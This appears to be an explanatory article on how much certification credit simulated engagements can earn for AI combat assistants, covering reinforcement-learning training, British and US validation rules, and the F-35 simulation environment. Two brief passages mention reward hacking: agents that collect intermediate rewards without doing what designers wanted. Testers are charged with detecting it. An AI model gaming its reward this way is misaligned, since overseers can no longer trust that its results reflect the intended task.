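# Certification credit for combat AI assistants trained and tested mainly in simulation

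## Combat assistants, simulators and the meaning of certification credit

A combat assistant is software that advises a fighter pilot on tactics or carries out manoeuvres under the pilot's authority. Developers train and test it mostly in simulated engagements, because real ones are rare, dangerous and secret. Before an air force can use an assistant in service, officials must determine that the aircraft is safe to fly with the software aboard and that the software is useful in combat. Certification credit is an authority's acceptance that a piece of evidence shows, wholly or partly, that a system meets a requirement. How much credit authorities can give to simulated engagements is still an open question for combat assistants.

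The question became practical in 2025 and 2026, when German, Swedish and American organisations gave control of crewed fighters to software trained to fight in simulation. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*, a trade report from November 2026, describes flights in which Saab, the Swedish maker of the Gripen E fighter, let its own programs fly the aircraft after millions of simulated flight hours. Such trials need far less proof than entry into service.

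### Three assistants

Deciding when to fire a missile is hard partly because a missile has no fixed range. Its motor burns out early, and it then coasts, losing speed as it turns. At the same distance, it may be able to reach a target that flies straight but not one that turns and runs. Cockpit displays therefore show an engagement zone, with an outer limit, an inner region from which escape is unlikely, and a minimum distance below which the missile's fuze cannot arm. Dantas, Costa and colleagues (2025) argue in *PoKER* that these limits give the pilot little help at the distances between them. Their program instead estimates a probability of kill, which the pilot would be free to ignore. The Brazilian team simulated missile launches against manoeuvring targets, varied how far and how late the target turned, and converted each miss distance into a probability that the warhead destroys the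 target. They then fitted a model that predicts this probability from the situation at launch.

Centaur, a program from the German defence company Helsing, does more. Helsing (2025) reported that Centaur flew a Gripen E over the Baltic Sea in May and June 2025 in combat beyond visual range, where pilots find each other by radar rather than by sight. The software steered the aircraft and told the pilot when to fire. A safety pilot could take back control at any moment.

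An assistant that helps a pilot evade a missile can likewise give advice (turn now, in this direction) or act on its own. *Have Remy*, a project of the US Air Force Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works research arm, tested the automatic kind in late 2025 on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16. According to Defense One (2026), the jet received a simulated warning of a surface-to-air missile and the software flew the evasive manoeuvre. The head of Skunk Works said "the pilot didn't have to do anything" during this manoeuvre, but Aerospace America reports that the crew had taken off by hand, picked a scenario and a program on a tablet, and pressed "go". They took back the controls once the aircraft had dodged the missile, been hit by it or gone beyond its safety limits.

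In a dogfight, a close-range fight in which each aircraft tries to point its nose or weapons at the other, the assistant controls the flight path continuously. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes mock dogfights by such systems as now routine. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has moved from the one-of-a-kind X-62A to converting standard F-16s. DARPA (2026) reports that pilots of these F-16s use a switch to hand control to the software and take it back.

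Whether software advises the pilot or controls the aircraft matters a good deal for certification. A pilot who distrusts a kill probability can hold fire. But when software flies the aircraft at the limits of what the airframe and crew can withstand, a mistake has already moved the jet by the time anyone notices it.

### How simulated engagements train the software

Centaur learned by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error: the software learns whatever behaviour earns the highest score. (The Brazilian kill-probability model did not. It learned from simulated launches whose outcomes its makers already knew, a method known as supervised learning.) Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, set out the usual formulation. At each moment *t* the program, or agent, observes a state *s*, such as the positions and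 speeds of the aircraft and the missile. It chooses an action *a*, perhaps a roll or a pull on the stick. The simulator works out the next state, and a reward function *R* returns a number. A policy, written π, is a rule that picks an action for every state, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

π* = arg max E [ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than early ones.

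Suppose the designers of a missile-evasion agent give it one point for surviving and take one away for a hit. At first the agent's commands are close to random and it is hit in most runs. The training algorithm makes the actions that tended to precede survival more likely, and the cycle repeats many times. A single point at the end of a long engagement gives the agent little guidance, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way, such as for gaining distance. But an agent can collect these rewards without doing what the designers wanted, and the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) makes testers responsible for detecting such "reward hacking". In a duel, the opponent can be another copy of the learning agent, so that both sides improve together. Helsing uses this method, called self-play, to train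 Centaur.

All of this takes an enormous number of attempts. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports that training for *Have Remy* took hours and covered billions of simulated missions. At one minute per mission, one billion missions would take a single real aircraft about 1,900 years. A Helsing director told ZME Science that Centaur gained the equivalent of a million flight hours in 72 hours, or nearly 14,000 simulated hours per real hour. These are company figures and don't show how varied or realistic the hours were, but their scale explains why developers train in simulators. The live part of *Have Remy* consisted of half a dozen flights and a little over 100 test points, each a planned manoeuvre or measurement.

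More flying would not close the gap. If an agent learned by trial and error in a real aircraft, its early mistakes would include flying into the ground. Testers do not fire live missiles at crewed aircraft to see whether they can evade them. Real engagements are few, each begins differently, and the side that recorded them has good reason to keep the recordings secret. Even access to the missile model used in the Brazilian study is restricted, for reasons of "confidentiality and sovereignty".

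### Safe to fly, and useful in a fight

Airworthiness certification is the finding that an aircraft and its equipment are safe to fly in a stated configuration and use. Military authorities, not civil regulators, generally make this finding for combat aircraft. In the US Air Force, a senior engineering official designated as the technical airworthiness authority makes the decision. Britain has its Military Aviation Authority and Germany the Luftfahrtamt der Bundeswehr. *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems*, a master's thesis from Munich (Capdevila Llompart, 2023), notes that efforts to adapt the rules to machine learning have gone further in civil than in military aviation, although military software must handle evasive manoeuvres, target identification and weapons.

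Operational test is the separate evaluation of whether a system works in realistic combat conditions. Each US military service has an independent organisation for it, such as the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center. For major programmes, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation also approves the test plan and sends a separate assessment to the defence secretary and Congress. Testers distinguish practice runs from runs for record, which are the simulated or live trials whose results count in the official evaluation.

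A single simulated run can be good evidence for one of these decisions and poor evidence for the other. Imagine a run of the missile-evasion agent in which the warning sounds, the agent rolls the jet onto its back and pulls, and the missile passes 80 metres behind the tail. The airworthiness official wants to know whether the aircraft stayed within its load limits and above its minimum height, and whether the pilot could have taken over. The answers depend mainly on how well the simulator reproduces the F-16 and its controls. If engineers have checked that against real F-16 flights, the run can count, even with a crude missile in it, because the missile is there only to provoke the manoeuvre. (A real missile might provoke manoeuvres that the crude one never does, so the credit would cover what the agent did in the run and not everything it might do.)

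The operational tester wants to know whether the pilot would have survived. That depends on those 80 metres, which in turn depend on the missile's radar seeker, steering and remaining speed. If the simulator's makers had to guess at these, the run is weak evidence of survival, however accurate the model of the F-16 is.

*Have Remy* had this limitation even in the air, since the live jet was dodging a simulated missile. The participants told Aerospace America that they wanted to know whether training in simplified, randomised simulations would carry over to a real aircraft, and they concluded that it did. They said they had not set out to learn whether the agents could beat every missile, which was impossible in some scenarios. One episode from the flights shows how the two decisions can differ. To go left, an agent banked right and pushed the nose down, and the negative g left the crew floating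 out of their seats. An operational tester might accept that manoeuvre if it defeats missiles, but an airworthiness engineer would ask what it does to the airframe and whether the pilot can still reach the controls.

The kill-probability program never moves the aircraft, so the airworthiness questions are mostly about whether it interferes with other equipment or dangerously misleads the pilot. Nearly all the difficulty is in showing that its percentages are right.

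### Kinds of simulation

Military testers sort exercises by what is real in them. Live simulation puts real people in real equipment, virtual simulation puts real people in simulators, and constructive simulation has simulated people in simulated equipment. The tools that matter most for combat assistants are these:

| Simulation | What is real | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
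| Flight-dynamics model | Nothing; equations give the forces on the aircraft and its motion | Training, and very large numbers of test runs | Least reliable near the limits of flight, where combat happens |
| Hardware-in-the-loop rig | The aircraft's computers, sometimes also sensors and actuators | Timing, connections between systems, response to faults | Runs no faster than real time; the outside world is still a computation |
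| Piloted simulator | The pilot, and a copy of the cockpit | Warnings, workload, handing control over and back | No sustained g-forces and no danger; few runs in a day |
| Constructive battle simulation | Nothing; software plays the crews on both sides | Tactics and outcomes over a whole engagement | Enemy equipment and behaviour are assumptions |

The tools overlap, because piloted simulators and battle simulations each contain a flight model, often a simplified one, and errors in that model affect their results. Battle simulations also rely on synthetic threat data: computer-generated enemy aircraft, missiles, radars, jamming and tactics. Developers usually start with cheap tools and move to expensive ones. *Have Remy* began with dozens of agents and moved the best of them from low- to medium- to high-fidelity simulators. The students sat in a simulated cockpit to watch the manoeuvres they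 were about to fly, and the project flew at least five agents.

Purely computed simulations are attractive mainly for their speed, but the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that some decision software works properly only in real time. Running it faster may change its behaviour, and then even a very large number of results would describe a system slightly different from the one that will fly.

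### Verification, validation and accreditation

Three checks, called verification, validation and accreditation, help determine whether any of these tools can be trusted. Verification checks whether a simulation does what its designers specified, for example whether the code correctly computes the steering law specified for a missile. Validation checks how closely the simulation matches the real world for a stated use, for instance by comparing the simulated missile's path with tracking data from real firings. A simulation can pass verification and fail validation if its code correctly follows a specification that doesn't match the real missile. Machine-learning engineers also use "validation" for a different activity, checking a model during training against data held back for that purpose. Accreditation is the official decision that a simulation is acceptable for a stated use. Accreditation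 for training pilots in radar procedures does not justify using the same simulator to estimate how many of them would survive in combat.

The department's autonomy guidebook calls for testers to check that simulated and live results match in their spread as well as their averages. Suppose real missiles miss by anything from 5 to 200 metres while simulated ones always miss by about 100. The averages might agree, but the simulator would still be useless for estimating survival. Testers also need reserved live data, which are real-world measurements they keep out of training and simulator tuning to use as an independent check. Without them, engineers may be comparing the simulator with the same flights they used to tune it.

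Learned software makes validation harder. A small change in its input can sharply change its output, and it can respond to fine detail in simulated data that human pilots and conventional programs ignore. For this reason, the Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems says the department expects a simulation accredited for conventional software to need fresh validation before it is used with a machine-learning system, and adds that the attempt "may not succeed". This validation is meant to detect the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and in the real aircraft.

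### Credit as a matter of degree

Certification credit for simulation comes in three degrees. At the highest, the authority accepts simulated runs in place of a live test. An engine failure during a low-level evasive manoeuvre is a natural candidate, because causing one deliberately in flight would be too dangerous. At the second, simulation reduces the number of live tests. The simulator predicts what will happen across a wide range of conditions, the aircraft flies a few of them, and if those predictions hold, the authority accepts the simulator's predictions for the rest. At the lowest, simulation only helps testers choose which live tests to fly, and simulated failures do not prove anything about the aircraft. For example, a search through a million simulated engagements might reveal a cluster of failures at a certain height and closing speed, which the testers then investigate in flight.

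The demands on the simulator rise steeply from the bottom of this scale to the top. When a simulator only helps to choose tests, an error in it may waste a flight or lead testers to miss a weakness they might have missed anyway. When simulation has replaced the live test, an error directly affects the decision, with no live test to catch it. The department's autonomy guidebook keeps mostly to the lower two degrees, treating simulation as a complement to live testing and a way to find the most economical live programme.

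Credit also applies to only one requirement, one use and one version of the software. Developers often retrain learned software, and each time somebody has to judge which of the old evidence still applies.

There are four main views on how much certification credit simulated evidence should earn. Regulators hold that it can earn credit for a stated use, in proportion to how well the simulation's makers have validated it for that use. Advocates of simulation want it to be the main evidence, with live flights as a check, because only simulation can cover enough of the situations an assistant will meet. Sceptics about testing reply that no feasible number of runs, simulated or live, can show that catastrophic failures are as rare as safety requires. Others would certify a runtime safeguard, a simpler and separately assured function that limits or overrides the learned software in flight, so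 that safety no longer depends on proving how the learned software behaves.

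## The regulators' view: credit for a stated use, in proportion to validation

Aviation authorities accept a simulation for one named purpose, rather than approving simulators in general. Its makers must first show that it matches reality closely enough for that purpose, and the authorities demand more proof when a wrong result would have more serious consequences. Validation is expensive because it usually requires flight tests. Requiring the fullest validation every time would discourage engineers from using cheap simulations to look for faults, but requiring none would mean relying on an unchecked program to judge whether a crew is safe.

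Regulators treat a live test as evidence only about the design it represents, much as they do a simulated run. The Military Aviation Authority's *Type Airworthiness Engineering (TAE) 5000 Series Regulatory Articles* (2026), Britain's rulebook for certifying military aircraft designs, requires the aircraft or part tested to match the proposed design closely enough. A later change to the design can invalidate the result.

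### Britain's RA 5812

The British rulebook covers simulation in RA 5812, the Military Aviation Authority's *Digital Models and Simulations Supporting Airworthiness-Related Decision-Making*. Its first part covers any simulation that supports an airworthiness decision, and its second applies when certification credit is sought for the results. The duty falls on the Type Airworthiness Authority, the official responsible for the airworthiness of one type of aircraft, who must satisfy the regulator. The current text, Issue 3, dates from 30 May 2025. It updated some references but kept the duties and scoring method of Issue 2.

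The official first assesses the simulation's level of influence, which is how far the decision depends on the simulation given the amount and quality of the other evidence. In its worked example, the authority uses five levels taken from a NASA standard. Because influence depends on the other evidence, an unchanged simulator can drop from the highest level to one of the lowest when flight-test results arrive.

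Next comes the consequence of a wrong decision. The official asks what would happen if the simulation were misleading and people relied on it anyway, and grades the answer on the scale that British military aviation uses for other hazards. Influence and consequence together give a criticality level, from D (least demanding) to A:

| Influence of the simulation | Minor: reportable injuries | Major: serious injuries | Critical: 1 or 2 deaths | Catastrophic: 3 or more deaths, or 1 member of the public |
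|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling: the only evidence | B | B | A | A |
| Significant: the main evidence, with support from another credible model or a similar system | C | B | B | A |
| Moderate: about as important as the other evidence | C | C | B | B |
| Minor: limited support for other evidence | D | C | C | B |
| Negligible: minimal support for tests of the real system | D | D | C | C |

At Level D, the developer may choose whether to apply the requirements of a recognised simulation standard. At Level C, the developer can adapt them, but needs the regulator's agreement for the results to earn credit. At Level B, the developer must meet all of them. Level A also requires a separate safety argument showing that the developer has dealt with the more serious consequences of an error. NASA's matrix has no equivalent of Level A. Its categories also cover less severe outcomes than the British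 categories of the same name (NASA counts a single death as catastrophic), so the British authority shifted the ratings towards the strict end when it adapted them.

Whatever standard the developer picks should cover at least where the input data came from, how uncertain the results are, how much they change when the assumptions change, whether the people running the simulation are competent, and how the developer controls later changes to it.

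A claim for credit then brings paperwork at fixed points in the certification process:

- The certification strategy describes in general terms how the developer will build and check its simulations.
- A Military Certification Review Item, which the official agrees with the regulator for each simulation or group of similar ones, sets out the level of assurance and how the developer will deliver it.
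- At Phase 3, the proposed certification programme names simulation as the means of compliance wherever that is the plan, and lists the documents that will support the claim.
- At Phase 4, the official submits those documents with the rest of the evidence that the aircraft meets its requirements.

The official also needs a plan to keep checking any simulation that continues to support decisions in service, such as a digital twin that tracks airframe wear.

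Much of this happens before anyone has results. The Military Aviation Authority presents early agreement as a way to protect the developer from rejection at the end. Early agreement also makes it harder to choose the standard of proof after seeing the results. The authority advises against building a simulation for a minor role and later using it for a major one, which it calls "typically very challenging". Developers of combat assistants may be tempted to do this because they already own the simulators in which they trained their software.

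### A missile-evasion program in the matrix

Suppose an air force wants to approve software that takes control of a two-seat fighter and dodges missiles. A bad manoeuvre could fly the jet into the ground and kill one or both of the crew, which the British scale calls critical. (If the wreckage could also kill somebody on the ground, the category becomes catastrophic. Where the air force means to use the software therefore affects how much proof it needs.)

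Suppose the developer has only simulation evidence: nobody has flown the software, nothing similar has flown on a similar jet, and no other model exists for comparison. The simulation's influence is then controlling, and the matrix gives Level A. The developer has to meet the whole chosen standard and then argue separately that an error in the simulator would not kill the crew. The authority leaves the content of that argument to negotiation but gives examples. One is a set limit on acceptable uncertainty. Another applies when a fast, simplified model stands in for a slow, detailed one. The developer would show that engineers can reconstruct the detailed model from the simplified one with reasonable accuracy. That could be an obstacle for combat assistants, because a simulator that runs billions of missions has to be fast.

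Suppose the developer instead flies the software on the real jet through most of its manoeuvres and uses simulation only to fill gaps, such as an engine failure halfway through a hard turn. The simulation's influence is then minor, and the matrix gives Level C. With the regulator's consent, the developer may leave out or adapt some requirements. The same simulator would need less assurance than before because the flights would probably expose a serious error in it.

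Level B covers everything in between. More flying will not lower the requirement below Level C, because the column for one or two deaths has no D. The regulator always has a say in how the developer adapts the standard.

The drop from A to B looks too easy. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines influence so that credible results from a second simulation are enough to reduce it from controlling to significant, even if neither the system nor anything like it has flown. But two simulations can agree because both contain the same guess about the enemy's missile. A careful official could refuse to call the second one credible, though the definition does not require it to be independent of the first.

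The British authority offers the matrix as one acceptable method among others, and notes that a simulation used to support software development would most likely come under DO-330, the civil standard for qualifying software tools. DO-330 addresses whether an error in a tool could put a fault into the airborne software or hide one already there. A simulator used to train a combat assistant could introduce a fault, and one used to test it could hide a fault. A developer might therefore have to justify the simulator both as a tool and as a source of evidence about the aircraft.

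### Grading the validation itself

A criticality level sets how much assurance the developer must provide. NASA separately grades how much validation the developer has achieved, on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 0 means there is insufficient evidence. At Level 1, the concept behind the model suits the problem and fits what engineers already know. Level 2 requires the key outputs to agree with data from a sufficiently similar system. Level 3 requires them to agree with data from the real system in a representative environment. At Level 4, all outputs agree with the real system across its full range of operation in its real environment.

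The parts of a missile-evasion simulator would receive very different grades. A model of the F-16 that engineers have compared with instrumented F-16 flights might reach Level 3. A model of a foreign missile, built from intelligence reports and from firings of a friendly missile of the same class, could reach Level 2 at best, and only if specialists accept that the two missiles are similar enough.

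NASA gives no partial credit within a level and warns against combining the grades for different factors. Excellent checking of the code therefore can't make up for weak validation. Since March 2024 the agency has also separated the assessment of a simulation from the assessment of its results. Its engineers grade the simulation by the time they release it, and the results when somebody uses it for a decision. A sound simulator can still produce poor evidence if a test team runs it in conditions for which nobody built it. (RA 5812 still cites the edition that this one replaced.)

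### The American manual: one region at a time

RA 5812 deals with whether an aircraft is safe to fly. DoDM 5000.102, the Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), is the US rule for evaluating whether a weapon works in combat. It applies whenever simulated results count for record in place of live data that the evaluation would otherwise need.

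The service's operational test agency decides whether to accredit a simulation. It first writes down its acceptance criteria, including how much uncertainty it can accept for the intended use. The simulation's manager then writes a validation plan that lists the outputs to compare with live data, the conditions to vary and the share of those conditions that live tests will cover. Engineers predict the result of a live test, fly the test, compare the result with the prediction and refine the simulation, and they repeat this as the weapon matures. They may not validate a simulation with the same data they used to build or tune it. The agency must finish the accreditation before the runs for record start, unless the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation grants a waiver.

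Accreditation is limited to particular conditions as well as a particular use. A weapon's operational envelope is the full range of conditions in which it has to work, and the agency can accredit the simulation only for the parts of that envelope where validation is complete. Suppose a test team has compared its missile-evasion simulator with live flights between 5,000 and 9,000 metres, against one missile at a time. Accreditation on that basis would not extend to two missiles arriving together at 300 metres. The simulator would still produce a survival rate for that engagement, in the same format as its other results.

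The department also requires a numerical estimate of the uncertainty in every result that counts. It separates statistical uncertainty, which comes from chance and shrinks as the runs accumulate, from systematic uncertainty, which comes from a constant error in the model and does not shrink at all. For an estimated survival rate, the distinction takes a simple form. Let *p* be the survival rate that the simulator would give after endless runs, and *b* the difference between *p* and the true rate. The average squared error of an estimate from *n* independent runs is then

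b² + p(1 − p)/n

Suppose the simulated missile turns too slowly, so the simulator's rate is 90 per cent when the true rate is 80. With 100 runs, chance alone typically moves the estimate by about 3 percentage points. With a million runs, that falls to 0.03 of a point, so the estimate looks very precise but is still about 10 points too high.

Testers can estimate *b* directly only if they have live results to compare. Without them, the department still expects a figure, and suggests methods such as running the simulation many times with different values for whatever is unknown. If survival ranges from 55 to 95 per cent as the missile's assumed turning ability varies, the report should give that range, because a single percentage would hide the uncertainty. But the range depends on experts' judgment of which values are plausible. If the real missile's turning ability is outside those values,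 the real survival rate may be outside the reported range.

Test teams should collect live data so that the simulation has to extrapolate as little as possible. If they have no live data, they can run a sensitivity analysis, compare the simulation with a more detailed one, consult specialists, or break the model into parts and validate each part and the connections between them. They must then report the limitations with the results. Even then, the lack of live data "may prevent the accreditation".

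The department makes one allowance, for using physical laws to extend a result from conditions with live data to conditions without it. This helps far more with modeling the aircraft than with modeling the enemy. Engineers know how air density changes with height, so they can extend an aerodynamic result somewhat below the lowest altitude flown. They have no comparable way to predict how an opposing pilot will react to a tactic that no opposing pilot has seen. The department still lists simulating threats as a legitimate use of simulation when real ones are unavailable, and the combat simulator for the F-35 fighter is the best-known American example.

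The manual has not changed since December 2024, but the institutions around it are less stable. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list under the department's newer name, has entries as late as July 2026 and shows no amendment to the manual. According to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the defence secretary ordered the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in May 2025 to cut civilian staff and end functions that were redundant or not required by law. A further memorandum in November 2025 called for less test oversight. GAO reports that by March 2026 Pentagon officials planned to revise the policies on weapons testing. Accreditation relies on independent people reading the validation reports, so having fewer reviewers could weaken it even if the manual stays the same.

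### Why approval for training does not carry over

Under *Recommended Practice for Using Modeling and Simulation for Certification of Aircraft* (ARP7094, 2025), from the engineering standards body SAE International, a team that proposes a qualified training device for certification still has to show that the device's modelling is good enough for the requirement in question. By that standard, an air force that wanted to use its approved F-16 training simulator as a source of certification evidence would have to make a new case for it. SAE wrote the document mainly for air taxis and other new kinds of civil aircraft, though its scope allows for other types.

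A training simulator works if pilots who practise in it later do the right thing in the aircraft. Suppose the simulated jet starts to shake slightly too late as it approaches a stall in a hard turn. An instructor may not mind, because the pilot still learns to ease the pull when the shaking begins. But an engineer checking whether missile-evasion software keeps clear of the stall needs the simulator to have the correct angle and speed for it, and a small error could reverse the answer. Training simulators also tend to be most accurate in the flying that pilots practise, while a program that learned by trial and error may fly the jet in ways no syllabus includes, as one *Have Remy* agent did.

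An EU-funded project, Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation (RoCS), developed a more detailed way to judge such claims. It produced guidance on using simulation in place of some helicopter flight tests, including dangerous ones such as engine failures during take-off. Its engineers rate influence, which is how much of the flight-test evidence the simulation would replace. They separately rate predictability, which depends on how far the conditions of interest are from those in which the model was validated. Credibility is how much confidence the supporting evidence justifies. A claim with high influence and low predictability needs very strong support and may not be worth attempting.

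The British matrix has no axis for predictability. Suppose the missile-evasion developer wants credit for two simulated engine failures, one at a speed between two speeds already flown and the other at a height and g-load beyond any already flown. If the simulation is the main evidence in both cases and a mistake could kill the same two people, RA 5812 gives both the same criticality level. The difference in predictability would have to emerge later, when the developer characterises the uncertainty, whereas the RoCS approach would show it from the start.

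### Where the rules stop short of learned software

These rules were all written for simulators, and they give little guidance on software that learned its behaviour inside one. The US manual for such software is DoDM 5000.101, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), which took effect on the same day as DoDM 5000.102. It covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems but focuses on supervised learning as the most mature area, and it excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and other advanced types until test procedures for them mature. As of July 2026, the official list showed no amendment to this manual either.

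The exclusion would apply to some of the assistants now in development but not others. If the US military bought the Brazilian kill-probability program, which was trained by supervised learning, DoDM 5000.101 would cover it. The manual would not cover Centaur, which was trained by reinforcement learning. Centaur would therefore have fewer procedures written for it, even though it has more control over the aircraft.

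Exclusion does not ban the software or exempt it from operational testing, and DoDM 5000.102 would still govern any simulation whose results replaced live data. But the procedures specific to AI would not apply. For systems those procedures cover, the Department of Defense requires testers to keep an independent set of test cases that the developer never sees, including some unlike anything in the training data. Test plans must state when and how often the developer retrains the software and what retesting follows. The department also wants a way to detect when conditions in service drift from those in the data.

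Many of these procedures assume a dataset of inputs, usually with a correct answer for each. Reinforcement learning has no such dataset, because the agent's own choices determine which situations it meets, and there is often no single correct action. A tester could hold back enemy tactics or starting positions for testing instead, but would then have to decide how many are enough and how much they need to differ from those used in training. The department's guidebook on AI-enabled systems discusses some hazards of reinforcement learning, such as reward hacking, but it is only advice, unlike the manual, which is policy.

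Civil regulators have set similar limits. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by the engineers Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, compares the European and American approaches as of 2025. It reports that EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, would at first accept only supervised learning that takes place before the software enters service. EASA would also refuse learned components at assurance levels A and B, which cover functions whose failure would have the most serious consequences. Its guidance acknowledges reinforcement learning but does not yet fully address it. Its early policies concentrate on software that assists or works with a person, and leave more independent automation for later.

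A program trained by reinforcement learning that flies a crewed jet through aggressive maneuvers would probably fail both of EASA's conditions. EASA does not certify combat aircraft, but its position matters because military authorities borrow heavily from civil practice, as in RA 5812's use of DO-330.

The planned industry standard has taken longer than hoped. A joint committee of SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE has worked since 2019 on a standard for developing and assuring aeronautical systems that use machine learning, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. A draft went out for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). Slides from the same month (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target, while a EUROCAE listing gives 31 December 2026. Even on the earlier date, developers would have had only a few months'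 experience with the standard by the end of 2026. A standard for developing machine-learning systems also does not by itself settle how much certification credit simulated dogfights should earn.

### Do rules for physics models fit learned tactics?

One objection is that this approach suits physics better than tactics. Engineers who have checked a flight model at 400 and 500 knots can usually trust it at 450, because the forces on an aircraft mostly change smoothly with speed. A learned tactic may not change smoothly. For example, an agent may break right when a missile is slightly left of the nose, break left when it is slightly right, and hesitate somewhere in between. Successful tests on both sides would reveal little about the middle. If the software can behave differently at any point within a region, tests at a few points don't seem enough to justify accrediting it for the whole region.

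Feedback makes this worse, because each command the agent issues changes the situation it responds to next. A simulator can be within tolerance on every individual measurement and still give the agent a slightly wrong closing speed as it chooses between two manoeuvres, after which the simulated and real engagements diverge completely. Comparing the simulator with flight data one quantity at a time could miss this.

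Conventional software standards don't fill the gap. They require engineers to write down what the software should do and trace each line of code to a requirement. A neural network's behaviour depends on a large set of learned numbers, so no line of code corresponds to "turn away from the missile". Testers of ordinary software also measure how much of the code their tests have exercised. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every neuron in a network is active to some degree on every input, so a single test case can score 100 per cent. In SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), the joint SAE and EUROCAE committee concluded that traditional methods of development assurance were not enough on their own.

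Regulators can answer much of this by separating the simulator from the software. The simulator represents the world, and engineers can still validate its flight model in the usual way because it is a physics model. The software needs no model, because the test team can run the actual program inside the simulator. Abrupt changes in its behaviour are then a reason to run more cases, spaced more closely, which is easy in simulation. The feedback problem calls for comparing whole engagements as well as single measurements. The team can fly the software, run the simulator from the same starting conditions, and check whether the software makes the same choices in both. This answer works well for the aircraft but less well for the enemy, whose decisions, like the software's, are not a matter of physics.

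For the software itself, EASA asks for what it calls learning assurance, which is planned evidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the result performs well on cases outside its training. Developers must justify a numerical bound on how much worse the software could do on new inputs. They must also freeze the trained software and show that moving it to the aircraft's computers has not degraded its behaviour. These requirements address the objection directly, but EASA framed them around supervised learning, where "performs well" has a clear meaning.

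Regulators also begin where mistakes do little harm. The US Federal Aviation Administration has worked through individual projects, and Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one from Collins Aerospace, a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot can ignore the recommendation, and Collins chose the project as a low-risk trial. The company and the agency agreed what evidence would show compliance and recorded the agreement in a formal paper. The kill-probability program could plausibly follow a similar path to airworthiness approval, since it too only advises. An agent that flies evasive manoeuvres is very different from a cruise-altitude adviser, so success with the adviser offers little guidance on how to assess the agent.

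The regulators' position therefore gives clearer grounds for refusing credit than for granting it. It gives good reasons to withhold credit from a million simulated engagements that use an unvalidated missile model, but offers no agreed method for validating learned tactics. It also depends on live data, which combat assistants mostly lack. The hundred or so live test points of *Have Remy* might support a model of the F-16 in a few regions of flight, but they could not cover many combinations of missile, altitude, speed and enemy tactic. An official following the rules would grant credit where the flights and the simulator agree, but would have to withhold it for most of the fight.

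## The case for simulation as the main evidence

Advocates of simulation point out that live flights cannot test most of the combat conditions for which regulators would withhold simulation credit. An official who insists on live evidence there must either refuse the assistant for good or approve it without knowing what it does in the conditions that matter most. The advocates would rather have millions of simulated engagements, checked against live flights where possible, than a few dozen sorties in easier conditions.

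The Pentagon's testing office, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), has moved some way towards this view. In the *Director's Introduction* to its 2023 annual report, acting director Raymond O'Toole wrote that testing must "lean more aggressively on automation, digital tools, and technologies". In one of his examples, testers fed simulated targets into live Patriot missile-defence batteries, so that crews using their own equipment faced missiles, jamming and cyberattacks at the same time.

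### What a test range cannot reproduce

A modern air-defence network has many radars, missile batteries and fighters that share information and cover one another's gaps. No test range has anything close to a full network. For the F-35's operational tests, the United States had 16 Radar Signal Emulators, ground transmitters that imitate modern air-defence radars. DOT&E reported that the F-35 program began moving 13 of them from Nevada to a sea range in California in August 2019 and had them ready in April 2020. The test team flew four missions against them in July 2020, eleven months after the move began.

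Testers also cannot fly a small fight and scale up the result. Smith (2018) argues in *Joint Simulation Environment*, a set of US Navy slides, that tests of a few aircraft against a few opponents no longer show what would happen across a whole theatre of war. Suppose a fighter survives one missile nine times out of ten. If the outcomes against two missiles were independent, it would survive both 81 per cent of the time. But the second missile may arrive while the jet is still slow from dodging the first, and the true figure could then be far lower. Tests against single missiles would not show how much lower, however many were flown.

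Live tests also give secrets away. Foreign ships, satellites and ground stations can watch an open range and record an aircraft's radar, jamming and movements. A combat assistant's tactics are also worth hiding, because an enemy who noticed that the program always breaks left in a certain geometry could aim where the jet will be.

Danger limits what testers can learn even from the flights they do make. In *Have Remy*, the missile-evasion project, the crews rightly took back the controls whenever the jet exceeded its safety limits, so the flight record stops where a failure might have begun. A simulator can continue the engagement past that point, even to a crash.

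Flight tests can also cover only a small share of the possible combinations of conditions. If six conditions matter (height, speed, missile type and so on) and each can take five values, there are 15,625 combinations. At about 100 test points per project, the *Have Remy* team would need to repeat its flights more than 150 times to try each combination once. A simulator can also replay an engagement from an identical start, with and without the assistant's advice. In the air, the wind, the pilots and the opening positions would differ between the two attempts, and those differences could easily hide a modest benefit.

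### The F-35's simulated trials

The United States has already relied on this argument for the F-35, its most expensive weapon programme. The Joint Simulation Environment is a battle simulator at a naval air station on the Patuxent River in Maryland. Pilots sit in copies of the F-35 cockpit, surrounded by domed screens, and fight together in one simulated battle. Smith's slides describe 14 cockpit simulators, thousands of simulated aircraft, ships and ground units, and detailed models of 17 surface-to-air missile systems. The simulated F-35 is a Lockheed Martin model called F-35 In-A-Box, and the simulator runs the jet's real mission software.

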